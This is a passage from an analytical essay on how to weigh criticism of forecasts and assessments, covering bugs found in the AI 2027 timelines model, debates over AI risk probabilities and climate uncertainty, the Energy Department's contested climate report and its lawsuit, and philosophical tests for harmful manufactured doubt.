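People can make all the same mistakes with AI time horizons. A critic of the *AI 2027* timelines model could repeat Douglass's error by demanding that the measured horizon match the average run. The fair comparison is with the spread of the runs plus METR's measurement error, though both are so wide that a match is only weak support for the model. Successive models from one company also build on each other, so the few data points behind the forecast probably hold less information than the same number of independent ones, much as 252 months of satellite data held only as much as about 16 independent months. Anyone who sees an upward bend in METR's chart could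 generate artificial horizons from a steady exponential, add noise of the size METR reports, and count how often a bend appears anyway. The starting date matters at least as much as it did for the satellites, because the doubling time is much shorter when measured from 2024, so forecasters and critics should both name their dates before the next model comes out. A critic who rejects the superexponential curve because it fits the past badly has to run the same backcast on the plain exponential.

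## Working out what a confirmed flaw changes

The superexponential curve in the *AI 2027* timelines model fitted the past badly, largely because of a programming error in the part that models how research speeds up as AI improves. Both sides tend to overestimate what a confirmed error settles, since someone still has to correct it, rerun the model and check whether the new result would change anyone's decisions.

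### The research multiplier

At each step the program uses a research multiplier, which is how much faster companies improve their methods than they would without AI. It starts at about 1.1 in spring 2025, and Lifland expected it to be 8.5 by the time a superhuman coder arrives. The code had to fill in the values between. If x is the share of the distance covered, the published version calculated

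multiplier = 1.1^(1 − x) × 8.5^x

Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the speed-up, which is the multiplier minus one, and then add the one back:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1^(1 − x) × 7.5^x

| Share of the distance covered | Published code | Intended formula |
|---|---|---|
| −25% (about 15 months before the start) | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.83 | 1.29 |
| 50% | 3.06 | 1.87 |
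| 75% | 5.10 | 3.55 |
| 100% | 8.50 | 8.50 |

The two versions agree at both ends. In between, the published one makes research much faster, which brings the forecast date forward. Before the start, its multiplier on research speed falls below 1, which would mean AI tools had slowed researchers down.

titotal found this by running the program backwards. Its overall pace of progress in 2022 came out at about 0.6, compared with about 1.1 in 2025. Jurkovic's own estimate was that chatbots and coding assistants had sped up progress by only 3 to 30% between 2022 and 2024. titotal concluded that the equation was bad and had no justification. AI Futures Project says that the equation in the code wasn't the one Lifland intended, and points out that the original code stored these settings with the one already subtracted. Either way, the published forecasts used the wrong numbers.

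After the repair, the project compared the backcast with six people's guesses about how much past AI systems had sped up research. It followed good practice by collecting the guesses before looking at the new backcast, and they roughly agreed with it. But all six people had worked with the project, and nobody had measured the speed-ups, so the check shows only that the formula now matches what its makers believe about the past.

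### A fitted curve that no forecast used

The gaps method starts from the date when AI reaches the required score on RE-Bench. The write-up shows an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, with an 80% range of early 2026 to early 2027 for that date. titotal searched the code and found nothing that used the curve. The program drew the date from a range each forecaster set by hand: September 2025 to January 2031 for Lifland, and August 2025 to November 2026 for Jurkovic.

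At first he went further, writing that the authors had left this setting out of their summary table and calling this probably the most clear-cut falsehood in the write-up. The setting was in another table, which he had missed. He corrected the post and apologised for using the word "falsehood", but he still thinks the write-up implied that the fitted curve was an input to the simulation.

AI Futures Project agrees that the wording was unclear and has changed it. It denies misrepresenting anything, pointing out that the write-up explained why the forecasters expected a slightly later date than the curve gave, and listed different forecasts for different people, which a single curve couldn't have produced. That is a fair answer to a charge of deception, but it doesn't explain what the curve was for. The project more or less concedes that the RE-Bench step had no point, blames this largely on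 time pressure, and left the step out of the rebuilt model.

Deleting the curve wouldn't change the forecast, but it should change how much evidence readers think supports the forecast. Anyone who believed this step came from benchmark data should now treat it as the judgement of the people who set the ranges.

### The graph that the model had not produced

The scenario's website also showed a graph with a curve running through the time horizons of past AI systems to a superhuman coder in March 2027. When titotal asked about it, Lifland confirmed that the timelines model hadn't generated the curve, which was meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. The graph put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and left out GPT-2 and GPT-3, whose horizons would have made the fit look worse.

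Well after the critique appeared, AI Futures Project found another bug in the same graph. The code made each doubling of the *logarithm* of the horizon 15% easier, but according to the caption, each doubling of the horizon itself should have been 15% easier. The project apologised for the bug and agreed that it should have plotted a real run or labelled the curve more clearly. It also thinks titotal overestimates the importance of the mistake.

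The graph mattered because people used it to judge new results. Scott Alexander, the blogger who wrote up the scenario, told readers that OpenAI's newest models had landed on the fast curve the project had predicted. Kokotajlo said that it was far too early to call but that the data seemed consistent with the superexponential prediction. AI Futures Project replies that the real model predicted lower horizons for 2025 than the graph did, so the new results would have looked like stronger evidence for early dates if people had compared them with the real model. That is right about the dates, but it's an awkward defence of the model, because a model whose central path was well below the results didn't predict them very well.

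### How far the forecast moved

AI Futures Project re-ran the time-horizon method with Lifland's settings, every correction prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few small improvements of its own. The median arrival date for a superhuman coder moved from August 2027 to November 2029, or from 28 to 55 months after publication in April 2025. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 dropped from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500 under its advertised bounty for finding mistakes.

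The interpolation bug alone accounts for nine months of the shift, so it would be wrong to credit titotal with all of it. But mentioning only the nine months makes the original model look more reliable than it was.

These figures also come from one method with one author's settings. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was already 2030, because he thought the factors the models left out would mostly cause delay. The correction barely conflicts with that view.

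Corrections can also bring dates forward. According to AI Futures Project, Davidson's takeoff model had some key parameters badly wrong, and fixing them moved its median for transformative AI (AI that reshapes the whole economy) from around 2040 to around 2030. This ten-year shift is a rounded figure from a group that expects early dates, but it is more than four times the size of the group's own correction and in the opposite direction.

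The direction of the errors found so far is weak evidence of the direction of the errors nobody has found. Critics who think a forecast is too early will look hardest for mistakes that make it too early. If nobody checks the late forecasts as carefully, the list of known errors will make early forecasts look uniquely bad.

### From a date to a decision

Suppose that preparing for an early superhuman coder costs C, and that it averts a loss L if one arrives by the end of 2027. If the chance of that is p, preparing pays on average when

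p × L > C, or p > C/L

With C set to 1, the correction has these effects:

| Loss averted (L) | Threshold (C/L) | Average net gain from preparing at 55% | At 30% | Does the correction change the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 4.50 | 2.00 | No, preparing still pays |
| 2.5 | 40% | 0.38 | −0.25 | Yes, preparing no longer pays |
| 1.5 | 67% | −0.18 | −0.55 | No, preparing never paid |

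A correction that nearly doubled the median wait reverses the choice only if the loss is between about 1.8 and 3.3 times the cost. Outside that range, someone could accept everything the critics found and still make the same choice.

The example makes the decision look easier than it is. The 55% and 30% are chances that a superhuman coder arrives, which wouldn't by itself cause the loss. If only one in five such arrivals would cause it, the relevant chances are 11% and 6%, and the correction reverses the choice in the first row, which it had previously left unchanged. A preparation that averts only half the loss has a similar effect, because it doubles the threshold. Someone who says that a flaw "doesn't change the conclusion" should be able to say what probability the conclusion needs.

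The date matters as well as the probability. A government that began in April 2025 and needed four years to set up an AI inspectorate would have finished 20 months after the old median date and seven months before the new one. A later forecast can strengthen the case for preparations that take years and weaken the case for emergency measures. It also leaves more time to wait for better evidence.

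### Whether to act on a weak model at all

titotal has nothing against toy models as an exercise. He objects to people basing life decisions on them, which he says he has seen happen with *AI 2027*. He advises readers to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that would go badly if they turned out to be wrong. He offers no forecast of his own, because he thinks it would also be shaky and would only make people overconfident.

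AI Futures Project agrees with that advice but finds it hard to follow without numbers. If extreme uncertainty means that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is equally likely to arrive in each of the next thousand years, the chance for the next three years is 0.3%. If it means giving some weight to the views of people who build AI, many of whom expect AGI soon, the chance is much higher. Lifland gives the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at the start and pays off over a career. Someone who sees a 10% chance of AGI before graduation might reasonably still go. Someone who refuses to name a number still has to decide, and will rely on an unstated assumption about AGI that nobody can examine.

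This is a good argument for making an estimate, but a weaker one for using this particular model. The project says that a model plus intuition beats intuition alone, yet in this case the intuition held up better than the model. Lifland's overall median was later than either method's from the start, and once outsiders had helped to correct the first method, its median moved close to his. The better reason to publish a model is that outsiders can find its mistakes, as they did here, which they couldn't do with an intuition.

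In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a different objection. They object to estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity, and to governments using those estimates to justify restrictions. They say that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic by citing similar past events, using a reliable theory, or having a good record. Insurers can cite past accidents, and scientists estimating the risk from asteroids can combine evidence from thousands of small impacts with physics. Human extinction by AI has no close precedent and no such theory.

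A good forecasting record doesn't help much either, as a thought experiment in the essay shows. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a figure below 1%, and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Telling from their scores which forecaster is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

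The estimates also vary widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the middle half of AI experts' estimates for extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, with a median of 3%. The median among practised forecasters was 0.38%. If the threshold for acting were 1%, the median expert would act and the median forecaster wouldn't. At 0.1%, both would act, and so would an expert at the bottom of the experts' range. Unreliable probabilities can therefore be good enough for deciding whether to take a minor precaution but useless for deciding on a burdensome one.

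That fits part of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They want governments to act, and they favour policies that make sense across a range of risk estimates. But they also want those policies to be helpful on balance even if the risk is negligible. Taken literally, that condition would rule out a lot of insurance, such as fire insurance, which costs money and pays nothing if there is no fire.

They also say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. A reader commenting on the essay asks how they can know this if nobody can estimate the risk. In their footnote on the burden of proof, they say that people who want governments to limit freedom must justify their estimates first. That is a reasonable rule about who has to produce evidence, but it doesn't answer the reader's question, because it provides no evidence that restrictions would increase the risk.

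Their argument mostly doesn't apply to the *AI 2027* timelines model. They accept forecasts of AI milestones and don't object to companies or individuals using extinction forecasts privately. They do warn that, when milestones are defined by benchmarks, a score may reveal little about real work. A superhuman coder is at least a defined milestone, and people can eventually check whether it has arrived.

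### When more uncertainty means more expected damage

Lewandowsky, Risbey and colleagues (2014) argue in *Scientific uncertainty and climate change* that more uncertainty is a reason for more concern, whereas people who oppose climate policy often say that the science is too uncertain to justify the cost. They begin by pointing out that continuing to emit is also a decision, because it adds carbon dioxide to the air.

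Their main argument depends on how damage grows. Suppose damage equals the square of the warming. A certain warming of 3°C then does 9 units of damage. If the warming could be 2°C or 4°C with equal chances, the average damage is (4 + 16)/2, or 10. For 1°C or 5°C it is 13. The average warming is 3°C every time, but the bad outcome adds more damage than the good one removes. This happens with any convex damage curve, meaning one on which each extra degree does more harm than the last. For squared damage, if the average warming is μ and its standard deviation is σ,

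average damage = μ² + σ²

Lewandowsky and colleagues simulated the effect with an average climate sensitivity of 3°C. When they raised the standard deviation from 0.5 to 2.5°C, the average damage rose from 9.3 to 14.8 units. The chance of a sensitivity above 5°C rose from 0.06% to 14.5%. The chance of one below 2°C also rose, from 0.9% to 42.5%, so anyone who looked only at the most likely outcomes would think the outlook had improved.

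The result holds only if the average stays the same. If a critic shows that average sensitivity is 2.5°C rather than 3°C, and that the standard deviation is 1.5°C rather than 0.5°C, the average damage falls from 9.25 to 8.5 even though the standard deviation has tripled. Lewandowsky and colleagues state this condition clearly, but they go too far in concluding that *any* appeal to uncertainty should increase concern. Some criticisms show that the central estimate is too high, as the IPCC in effect accepted when it gave the hot models less weight.

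They also argue that disagreement among experts makes a high risk more likely. Under the same condition, this argument is much weaker. If every expert says there is a 20% chance of passing 4°C, the overall chance is 20%. If half say 0% and half say 40%, and both groups are equally credible, it's still 20%. The disagreement makes both very high and very low estimates more common, so a policy-maker who cares about the average loss has no new reason to act.

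For sea level, uncertainty has a more direct effect. Lewandowsky and colleagues report that if the sea is expected to rise by half a metre, with a standard deviation of 0.36 metres, coastal defences have to be raised by about a metre to keep the flood risk constant. The reason doesn't depend on a theory of economic damage, since defences that are too low fail when the sea rises more than expected. In a companion paper, they find that uncertainty also makes emission cuts more likely to miss a temperature target.

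Whether this carries over to AI depends on how the damage varies with when it arrives. Suppose preparations take three years, and a superhuman coder causes a loss of 10 if it arrives before they are finished and no loss if it arrives later.

| Forecast of the arrival | Average arrival | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| In 4 years for certain | 4 years | 0 |
| In 2 or 6 years, equally likely | 4 years | 5 |
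| In 2 years for certain | 2 years | 10 |
| In half a year or 3½ years, equally likely | 2 years | 5 |

Becoming less certain about when AI will arrive should worry people who expect it comfortably late, and reassure those who expect it before anyone is ready, because there may be more time than they thought. The climate result would apply in full if every extra month of preparation reduced the loss, but by less than the month before. That is plausible for some kinds of preparation, such as safety research where researchers do the easiest and most useful work first. Nobody has measured how the loss from AI changes with preparation time, whereas the economic models of climate damage at least all use convex damage curves.

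Lifland's May 2025 correction to *AI 2027* made his 80% interval on the time-horizon method much wider, but it also moved both ends and the median later. Someone who looked only at the wider interval and became more alarmed about 2027 would have missed that the chance for 2027 had gone down.

### From a flawed model to a small risk, and back

The most common misuse of a confirmed flaw is to conclude that the risk is small because the model is flawed. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe a version of this in climate politics, where people appeal to uncertainty but consider only the chance that things will turn out better than expected. The inference is invalid because discrediting a model only removes the support the model gave. Suppose a reader thought there was a 20% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and raised it to 40% after reading the forecast. If the forecast turns out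 to be worthless, the reader should go back to 20%, and would need separate evidence that AI progress will be slow to lower the estimate to 2%.

titotal doesn't make this mistake about dates. He thinks that even the very wide ranges in *AI 2027* understate the uncertainty. In passing, though, he says he is confident that a "software-only singularity" won't work, meaning a runaway improvement in AI software without more chips. Nothing in his critique of the timelines model supports that. The published estimates of the returns to AI research, most of which allow for both acceleration and slowdown, don't justify much confidence either way.

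The opposite mistake is to argue that because the date is uncertain, AGI could be imminent and we should plan as if it were. Becoming less certain about the date can lower the chance of an early arrival as well as raise it. If someone who was sure of a superhuman coder within two years decides that any time in the next twenty is equally likely, the two-year chance falls from 100% to 10%. AI Futures Project is more careful than this. It says that *AI 2027* should make many people think that AGI might come soon, and that they shouldn't be confident that it won't. But "nobody can rule it out" is equally true at 1% and at 50%, and a precaution that costs a tenth of the loss it averts is worth taking at 50% but not at 1%.

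## Tracing how a critical report was made and used

The argument that flawed models mean a small risk reached US regulators on 29 July 2025. That day the Department of Energy published a report in which five outside critics of mainstream climate science said that climate models exaggerate warming, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in a proposal to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding". That finding was the formal decision that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, and federal limits on emissions from cars and trucks depended on it. Two campaign groups sued, and a judge ordered the government to hand over its records, so outsiders can now trace the report from the first emails to the court case.

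### Five authors and a deadline

Energy Secretary Chris Wright, a former fracking executive, picked the authors in late March. John Christy and Roy Spencer produce the UAH satellite record, and Ross McKitrick is the economist who helped find the fault in the hockey stick. Judith Curry is a professor emerita at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Steven Koonin was once BP's chief scientist and served in the Obama administration. In his foreword, Wright says he chose them for their rigour and honesty and exerted no control over their conclusions. He had little need to control them, because the authors had publicly disputed mainstream assessments for years.

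Christy, Curry and colleagues (2025) write in *A Critical Review of Impacts of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* that they agreed to write the report on condition that no official would have editorial oversight, and that the government kept to that condition. They admit that a deadline of 28 May left too little time to review every topic fully.

That deadline came out of negotiations with EPA, according to emails quoted in a letter to the agency from the Environmental Defense Fund (2026), one of the groups that sued. The authors' first deadline seems to have been 30 April. Wright then asked EPA for 15 May, and the two sides settled on 28 May. Travis Fisher, a political appointee who ran the project for the department, told the authors that EPA had agreed to wait for their work and include it in its rule. To save time, the authors reused material they had written for other projects.

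EPA had the draft by the end of May, about seven weeks before the Department of Energy asked its own scientists to review it. In July Fisher reminded the authors that EPA's proposal already cited their findings by page number. He said they could make any corrections as long as everything stayed on its original page.

Eight anonymous reviewers from the department and its national laboratories received the nearly 150-page draft on Saturday 19 July and had to respond by Monday evening. The authors then had about two days to make changes. Fisher had told them they had the final say and that he expected them to reject most of the comments. Reviewers called parts of the draft "misleading" and "cherry picked". One wrote that the authors seemed to have chosen examples to emphasise uncertainty, and the authors formally responded, "Comments noted." The Environmental Defense Fund compared the two versions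 and found only very minor edits. McKitrick says the group responded fully to the reviewers, and one of the authors had called the reviewers' comments tough but constructive.

The authors also ran the draft through an AI tool, according to *Trump EPA Abandons Climate Working Group Report in Endangerment Finding Repeal*, an article on DeSmog, a site that campaigns against climate denial. The tool's output also included a criticism of cherry-picked references, in this case to work by McKitrick and Christy. Curry told the others that this feedback was far better than anything they would get from "real" scientists.

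The authors discussed an outside review, and one of them said that an early list of possible reviewers looked like "a bit of an echo chamber". The released emails contain no sign that such a review took place. The Department of Energy's *Notice of availability* (2025) described the published report as a draft and invited public comments for 30 days, although the authors' preface calls it the final report and EPA had already used it.

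### What the report says about models, and the answers

The report says climate models offer little guidance on how much carbon dioxide warms the planet, because their values for climate sensitivity range from 1.8 to 5.7°C. It argues for using estimates drawn from observed data, which give a lower and narrower range. It also says that models overestimate warming at the surface and higher in the atmosphere, and that researchers exaggerate future warming further by assuming implausibly high emissions.

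Carbon Brief, a climate news site, asked a wide range of climate scientists, including many whose papers the report cites, to check it. *Factcheck* (Tandon, Hickman and colleagues) lists more than 100 statements that these scientists considered false or misleading. *Climate Experts' Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* (Dessler and Kopp, 2025) collects longer responses from more than 85 scientists, who say the DOE report uses evidence selectively, overemphasises uncertainty and misquotes research.

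Curry (2025), in *DOE Climate Assessment Report*, went through the scientists' review chapter by chapter. She is an opponent, so her summaries of it need some care, but she also quotes the passages that she thinks help her own side. The answers on models come down to this:

| Claim in the report | Critics' answer | What both sides accept |
|---|---|---|
| Models disagree too much about climate sensitivity to offer guidance | The IPCC checks models against observations and other evidence before using them for projections | Some of the newest models warm too much or too little |
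| Estimates from observed data are better, and lower | The historical pattern of ocean warming can make such estimates too low | Little |
| Models warm too much above the surface | The measurements are too uncertain to call the models substantially deficient | There is a mismatch, and nobody has settled its causes |
| Models simulate US Corn Belt temperatures badly | The authors picked one of the worst regions, and models do well on global averages | Models do badly there |

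The range of 1.8 to 5.7°C is real, but the climate modeller Veronika Eyring told Carbon Brief that the IPCC already corrects for the models' biases in its projections. The report therefore criticises a range that the IPCC had stopped using in its main assessment.

The reviewers' answer to the second claim deserved a better reply than Curry gave. Calculating sensitivity from past warming assumes that the planet will keep responding as it has so far. But the oceans have warmed unevenly, in a pattern that may have temporarily limited global warming. If that pattern changes, the past record understates future warming. Curry says only that the reviewers "make much ado" about this. She also reports that they used the record temperatures of 2023 and 2024 to argue for a sensitivity of 4.5°C. If her summary is fair, their estimate is above the IPCC's likely range of 2.5 to 4°C and needs as much support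 as a low one.

Reviewers also conceded some points outside the chapters on models. David Lobell of Stanford told Carbon Brief that the direct benefits of carbon dioxide for plants are widely acknowledged, but he objected that the report didn't compare them with the harm from warming. In their review, the scientists accept that some historical records of extreme weather show no statistically significant trend, but add that changes may be happening anyway. Roger Pielke Jr., a policy scholar whom Curry quotes, answers that by the IPCC's own definition, the absence of a detected trend means that there is no change. He is right that nobody can claim to have detected a change in such a record. But a real trend can easily go undetected in a short, noisy record, so readers can learn little from the report's statement that most US extremes show no long-term trends unless they know how large a trend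 the tests could have found.

Andrew Dessler still rejected the report as a whole, writing that it raised no interesting question that scientists had overlooked. Pielke thought both documents had stronger and weaker parts, and that the Energy Department's report was better on his own subjects, emissions scenarios and extreme weather. He wasn't a complete outsider, though, because Energy officials had told him about the project in June and sworn him to secrecy. The authors later wondered whether they could "sneak in" his name as a reviewer.

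Carbon Brief's count of more than 100 statements is less damning than it sounds because it mixes errors with omissions. For example, its scientists labelled the statement that carbon dioxide enhances plant growth as misleading, though it is true but incomplete. Curry, however, understates the factual errors when she says they were mostly misspelt names and wrong citations. The report cites a 2024 paper to show that the planet's greening continues with no evidence of a slowdown, but according to the paper's abstract, drought had slowed the rate of greening.

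### The authors' defence

Curry complained that climate scientists had produced very little serious and constructive criticism. She made an exception for Carbon Brief, whose effort she appreciated, and congratulated Dessler's team on "actually behaving like scientists". By then she had drafted her own changes to the report, cutting several sentences on the sun's influence and adding material on hurricanes and tornadoes. She said none of the report's conclusions needed to change.

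She also pointed out that the scientists' review ran to 439 pages and took 30 days, which she thought weakened the complaint that her own group had worked too fast. Her point is fair, but more than 85 people shared the work on the review, and they only had to answer one document rather than assess a whole field.

The American Meteorological Society objected that the authors were unrepresentative and had emphasised a small set of findings. Curry calls these complaints political. The authors had said openly that they focused on topics that mainstream assessments leave out or play down. Writing such a supplement is legitimate, but it becomes a problem when an agency uses it as almost its only evidence about the state of the science. *Why EPA might purge climate skepticism from its endangerment repeal* (Chemnick, 2025) describes how EPA did this. The agency's proposal relied mostly on a legal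 argument, but it added an "alternative" argument, based almost entirely on the report, that the science no longer supported the endangerment finding.

### What the lawsuit produced

In August 2025 the Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. This law requires groups that advise the federal government to have a fair balance of members, meet in public and open their records. The five authors had met at least 18 times without public notice. The government first argued that they had merely reviewed the literature. Judge William Young said that description bordered on sophistry. Wright disbanded the group in September, and in December the government accepted that the law applied.

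On 30 January 2026 Young ruled that the group had been a federal advisory committee and that the department had acted unlawfully (Bloomberg Law, *Climate Working Group Violated Federal Law, Court Declares*, 2026). The case was about how the department had set up and run the group, so Young didn't have to decide whether climate models overestimate warming.

By then the government had released more than 100,000 pages. The clearest evidence of the report's purpose is an email of 19 April 2025, in which Fisher told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding. He said EPA had asked for the report to carry the Energy Department's name. He also called scientific integrity paramount and promised to do everything he could to preserve every word they wrote.

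Spencer wrote that day that about all he could hope for was enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call EPA's original reasoning into question. He added that his side would lose if votes or citation counts decided the matter. An honest dissenter could write that too, because counting papers is a poor way to settle a scientific question. Hoping for doubt is harder to excuse, because someone trying to find out how dangerous greenhouse gases are would have to be ready to report that the danger had grown.

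Other emails, however, show that several authors asked the department in May to publish their report well before EPA's proposal, because they feared that it would otherwise look politicised. Fisher warned them that this would be difficult, and they did not succeed. Another author was reluctant to tailor the text too closely to the endangerment finding. The report was also not simply a favour to industry, since Ford and Honda both told EPA that they had concerns about the repeal, and the National Association of Manufacturers had asked for a meeting to explain why industry needed the finding.

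The authors were also less independent than their preface suggests. Wright and his deputy commented on the draft in May, and the authors apparently revised it in response. *Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report*, from Inside Climate News, quotes EPA as saying it "did not engage at all" with the group. That may be literally true, because Fisher relayed messages between them. He sent EPA the table of contents in April and passed EPA's deadlines on to the authors.

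A plaintiff selected these quotations. The two groups first published about 700 pages, less than 1% of the total, and their excerpts include many insults and dark jokes. In one, McKitrick dismisses a review by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine as useless without having read it. Such remarks show hostility and closed minds, but people on all sides of disputes write rude things in private. Emails about deadlines, page numbers and the assignment are better evidence, since officials acted on them. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Records of Trump Administration’s Illegal "Climate Working Group" Available Online* now makes the rest public, so anyone who distrusts the selection can search it.

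### The rule that dropped the report

EPA announced its final rule on 12 February 2026, two weeks after the judgment. The rule repealed the endangerment finding on the legal ground that the Clean Air Act doesn't allow EPA to limit vehicle emissions for the sake of the global climate. In a footnote, EPA said that, given the concerns some commenters had raised, it "is not relying" on the report for any part of its decision. EPA didn't retract the scientific criticism, and said that its administrator still had doubts about the science behind the finding. But lawyers had told Chemnick that replacing the report with new scientific evidence would mean another round of public comment and months of delay.

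EPA's legal argument also has problems. *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, calls it weak because the Supreme Court ruled the other way in 2007, even though the writer once drafted a brief making the same argument.

The report concluded that US policy would have undetectably small direct effects on the global climate, and EPA also argues in the final rule that limits on vehicle emissions would be futile. In a court motion of July 2026, states, cities and campaign groups opposing the repeal say that EPA first based this argument on the report, then substituted a new analysis with undisclosed methods and data. Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, quotes the motion and dismisses the complaint as beyond trivial. If the complaint is accurate, it matters, because nobody outside EPA could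 have checked the new analysis before the rule became final.

The challenges to the repeal are before the federal appeals court in Washington. As of mid-August, the court had not set a timetable for the main arguments. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), published on the contrarian site Watts Up With That?, blames the delay on frivolous motions. On 5 October the judges refused to suspend the repeal while a group of young people challenge it, according to Lotshaw's *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (2026). The refusal keeps the repeal in force but does not decide whether it is lawful.

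### What a reader could have seen on the first day

Readers could have found most of the warning signs about this report on the day it was published, before a court ordered the release of the emails. Few critical reports lead to such an order.

| Question | Visible in July 2025 | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| Who commissioned the report? | An energy secretary who opposed the regulations chose five known critics | The deadlines depended on EPA's timetable |
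| Did anyone settle the conclusion beforehand? | Wright had asked for evidence that challenges the consensus | One author hoped to create enough doubt to undermine the finding |
| How open was the review? | Anonymous reviewers, all from the department and its laboratories | They had one working day, and the department apparently never published their comments |
| Did anyone correct the errors? | The department invited comments on a "draft" | Curry drafted changes, but by February 2026 no revised version had appeared |
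| What decision was the report timed for? | EPA published its proposal the same day | EPA had worked from the draft of May |

How a critic handles errors is more informative than who sponsored the report or when it appeared, since even a critic with a sponsor and a deadline can correct mistakes. An official sponsor tells us little because governments commission most big scientific assessments, including the IPCC's. Timing also tells us little, as Dessler and Kopp timed their review for a government deadline too. titotal corrected his post on *AI 2027* and apologised when he found that he had missed a table. McKitrick says the lawsuit prevented his group from answering the public comments or publishing a revision, and the suit did halt the group's work. But the lawsuit didn't stop the department from adding a note to its own website, which still presented the report's findings in May 2026.

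The choice of authors matters most for readers who can't check the technical claims themselves. Suppose a panel has an 80% chance of saying that climate models exaggerate warming if they do, and a 20% chance if they don't. A reader who starts at 50% should be 80% confident that the models exaggerate after hearing the panel say so. If the sponsor instead picks people who have a 95% chance of saying it either way, the reader should stay at 50%, however eminent the panel's members are.

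Their arguments may still be good, because a bad process doesn't make a technical claim false. The mismatch above the tropics is real, regardless of who chose Christy to write about it. A respectable process doesn't guarantee that a claim is true, since a scientific journal published the Douglass test even though it would usually reject a perfect model. When a sponsor has chosen authors for their known views, each statement may hold up when checked, and a reader should look for problems in what they left out, where they are more likely to be. The quickest way to find omissions is to read an assessment by people the sponsor didn't choose. The National Academies published one in September 2025, in time for EPA to read it, and concluded that the 2009 finding was accurate and that even stronger evidence now supported it.

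## Applying the philosophers' tests for harmful dissent

The emails behind the Energy Department's climate report became public within months because a judge ordered their release. Similar papers from the tobacco industry took about forty years to come out. Philosophers have used the tobacco industry's campaign and the fight over climate science to work out when criticism does more harm than good. Their tests concern settled findings that threaten somebody's business, so they apply only partly to AI forecasts.

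### The tobacco strategy

In 1954 the six major American cigarette makers founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. The committee offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence that smoking kills, according to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*.

A 1969 proposal from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson suggested putting replies to the health warnings inside cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," its author wrote, calling doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The passage, quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*, also recommends establishing a controversy "at the public level", so the author was trying to influence the public rather than win an argument among scientists.

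Three years later Fred Panzer, a public relations man at the industry's Tobacco Institute, described the strategy in a memo to the institute's president, reproduced by SourceWatch. He said that for nearly twenty years it had consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and calling for objective research as the only way to settle the question. Outsiders found the strategy hard to recognise because an honest scientist might also call for such research.

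In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway describe how a few scientists cast doubt on the evidence about smoking, climate change and other dangers. *On the Harms of Agnotological Practices and How to Address Them* (de Melo-Martín, 2023) adds cases in which companies manufactured agreement instead. In the 1990s, opioid makers paid for publications and talks that played down addiction and helped to build a medical consensus in favour of wider prescribing. In the 1960s and 1970s, the sugar industry sponsored research that blamed heart disease on fat and cholesterol, which drew attention away from sugar. Some historians dispute this account of the sugar research. If it is right, the studies were arguably sound, and the harm came from what they left out.

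### Biddle and Leuschner's four conditions

*Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (Biddle and Leuschner, 2015) opens with an offer by the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, to pay scientists $10,000 for results that contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. Most people feel that something is wrong with this offer, but the obvious explanations don't work. Scientists often set out to get a particular result, and an accepted theory tells them which one to expect. Money and fame can even help science by spreading researchers over more lines of work. Someone who cares *only* about money or politics probably does harm, but outsiders can rarely prove that a person has no other motive, and some contrarians sincerely believe what they say.

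Biddle and Leuschner therefore turn to inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that how much evidence we should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. We need to be surer that a drug is safe than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Biddle and Leuschner call the risk of wrongly judging a product dangerous a producer risk, because most of the harm falls on its makers. The risk of wrongly judging it safe is a public risk, because the harm falls on everyone else.

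Every study has to balance the two, so favouring one side isn't bias by itself. Their example of bias is research on bisphenol A, a chemical that resembles human oestrogen. About 90% of government-funded studies of low doses found a link with harm, but none of the industry-funded ones did. Some of the industry's researchers had used a strain of rat that barely responds to oestrogen, which broke the accepted rule in toxicology.

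A calculation shows why that is worse than being strict. Suppose a chemical does harm rats, and its effect is 2.5 times the standard error of the measurement in a sensitive strain but only a fifth as large in an insensitive one.

| Design of the study | Chance of a false alarm if the chemical is harmless | Chance of missing the harm if it is real |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive rats, usual 5% significance level | 5% | 29% |
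| Sensitive rats, stricter 1% level | 1% | 53% |
| Insensitive rats, usual 5% level | 5% | 92% |

The stricter significance level reduces false positives but misses more harms, and people can reasonably argue about that trade-off. Using insensitive rats greatly increases the number of missed harms without preventing any false positives. Biddle and Leuschner write that the choice of rat lowered the risk of false positives, which isn't true at a fixed significance level. The industry's researchers could have defended their choice only by showing that people are as insensitive as those rats.

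On this account, dissent from a hypothesis H harms the growth of knowledge if all four of these conditions hold:

1. **Severe consequences.** "The non-epistemic consequences of wrongly rejecting H are likely to be severe." Non-epistemic consequences are practical ones, such as illness or floods.
2. **Broken standards.** "The dissenting research that constitutes the objection violates established conventional standards." The rule about choosing responsive animals is such a standard.
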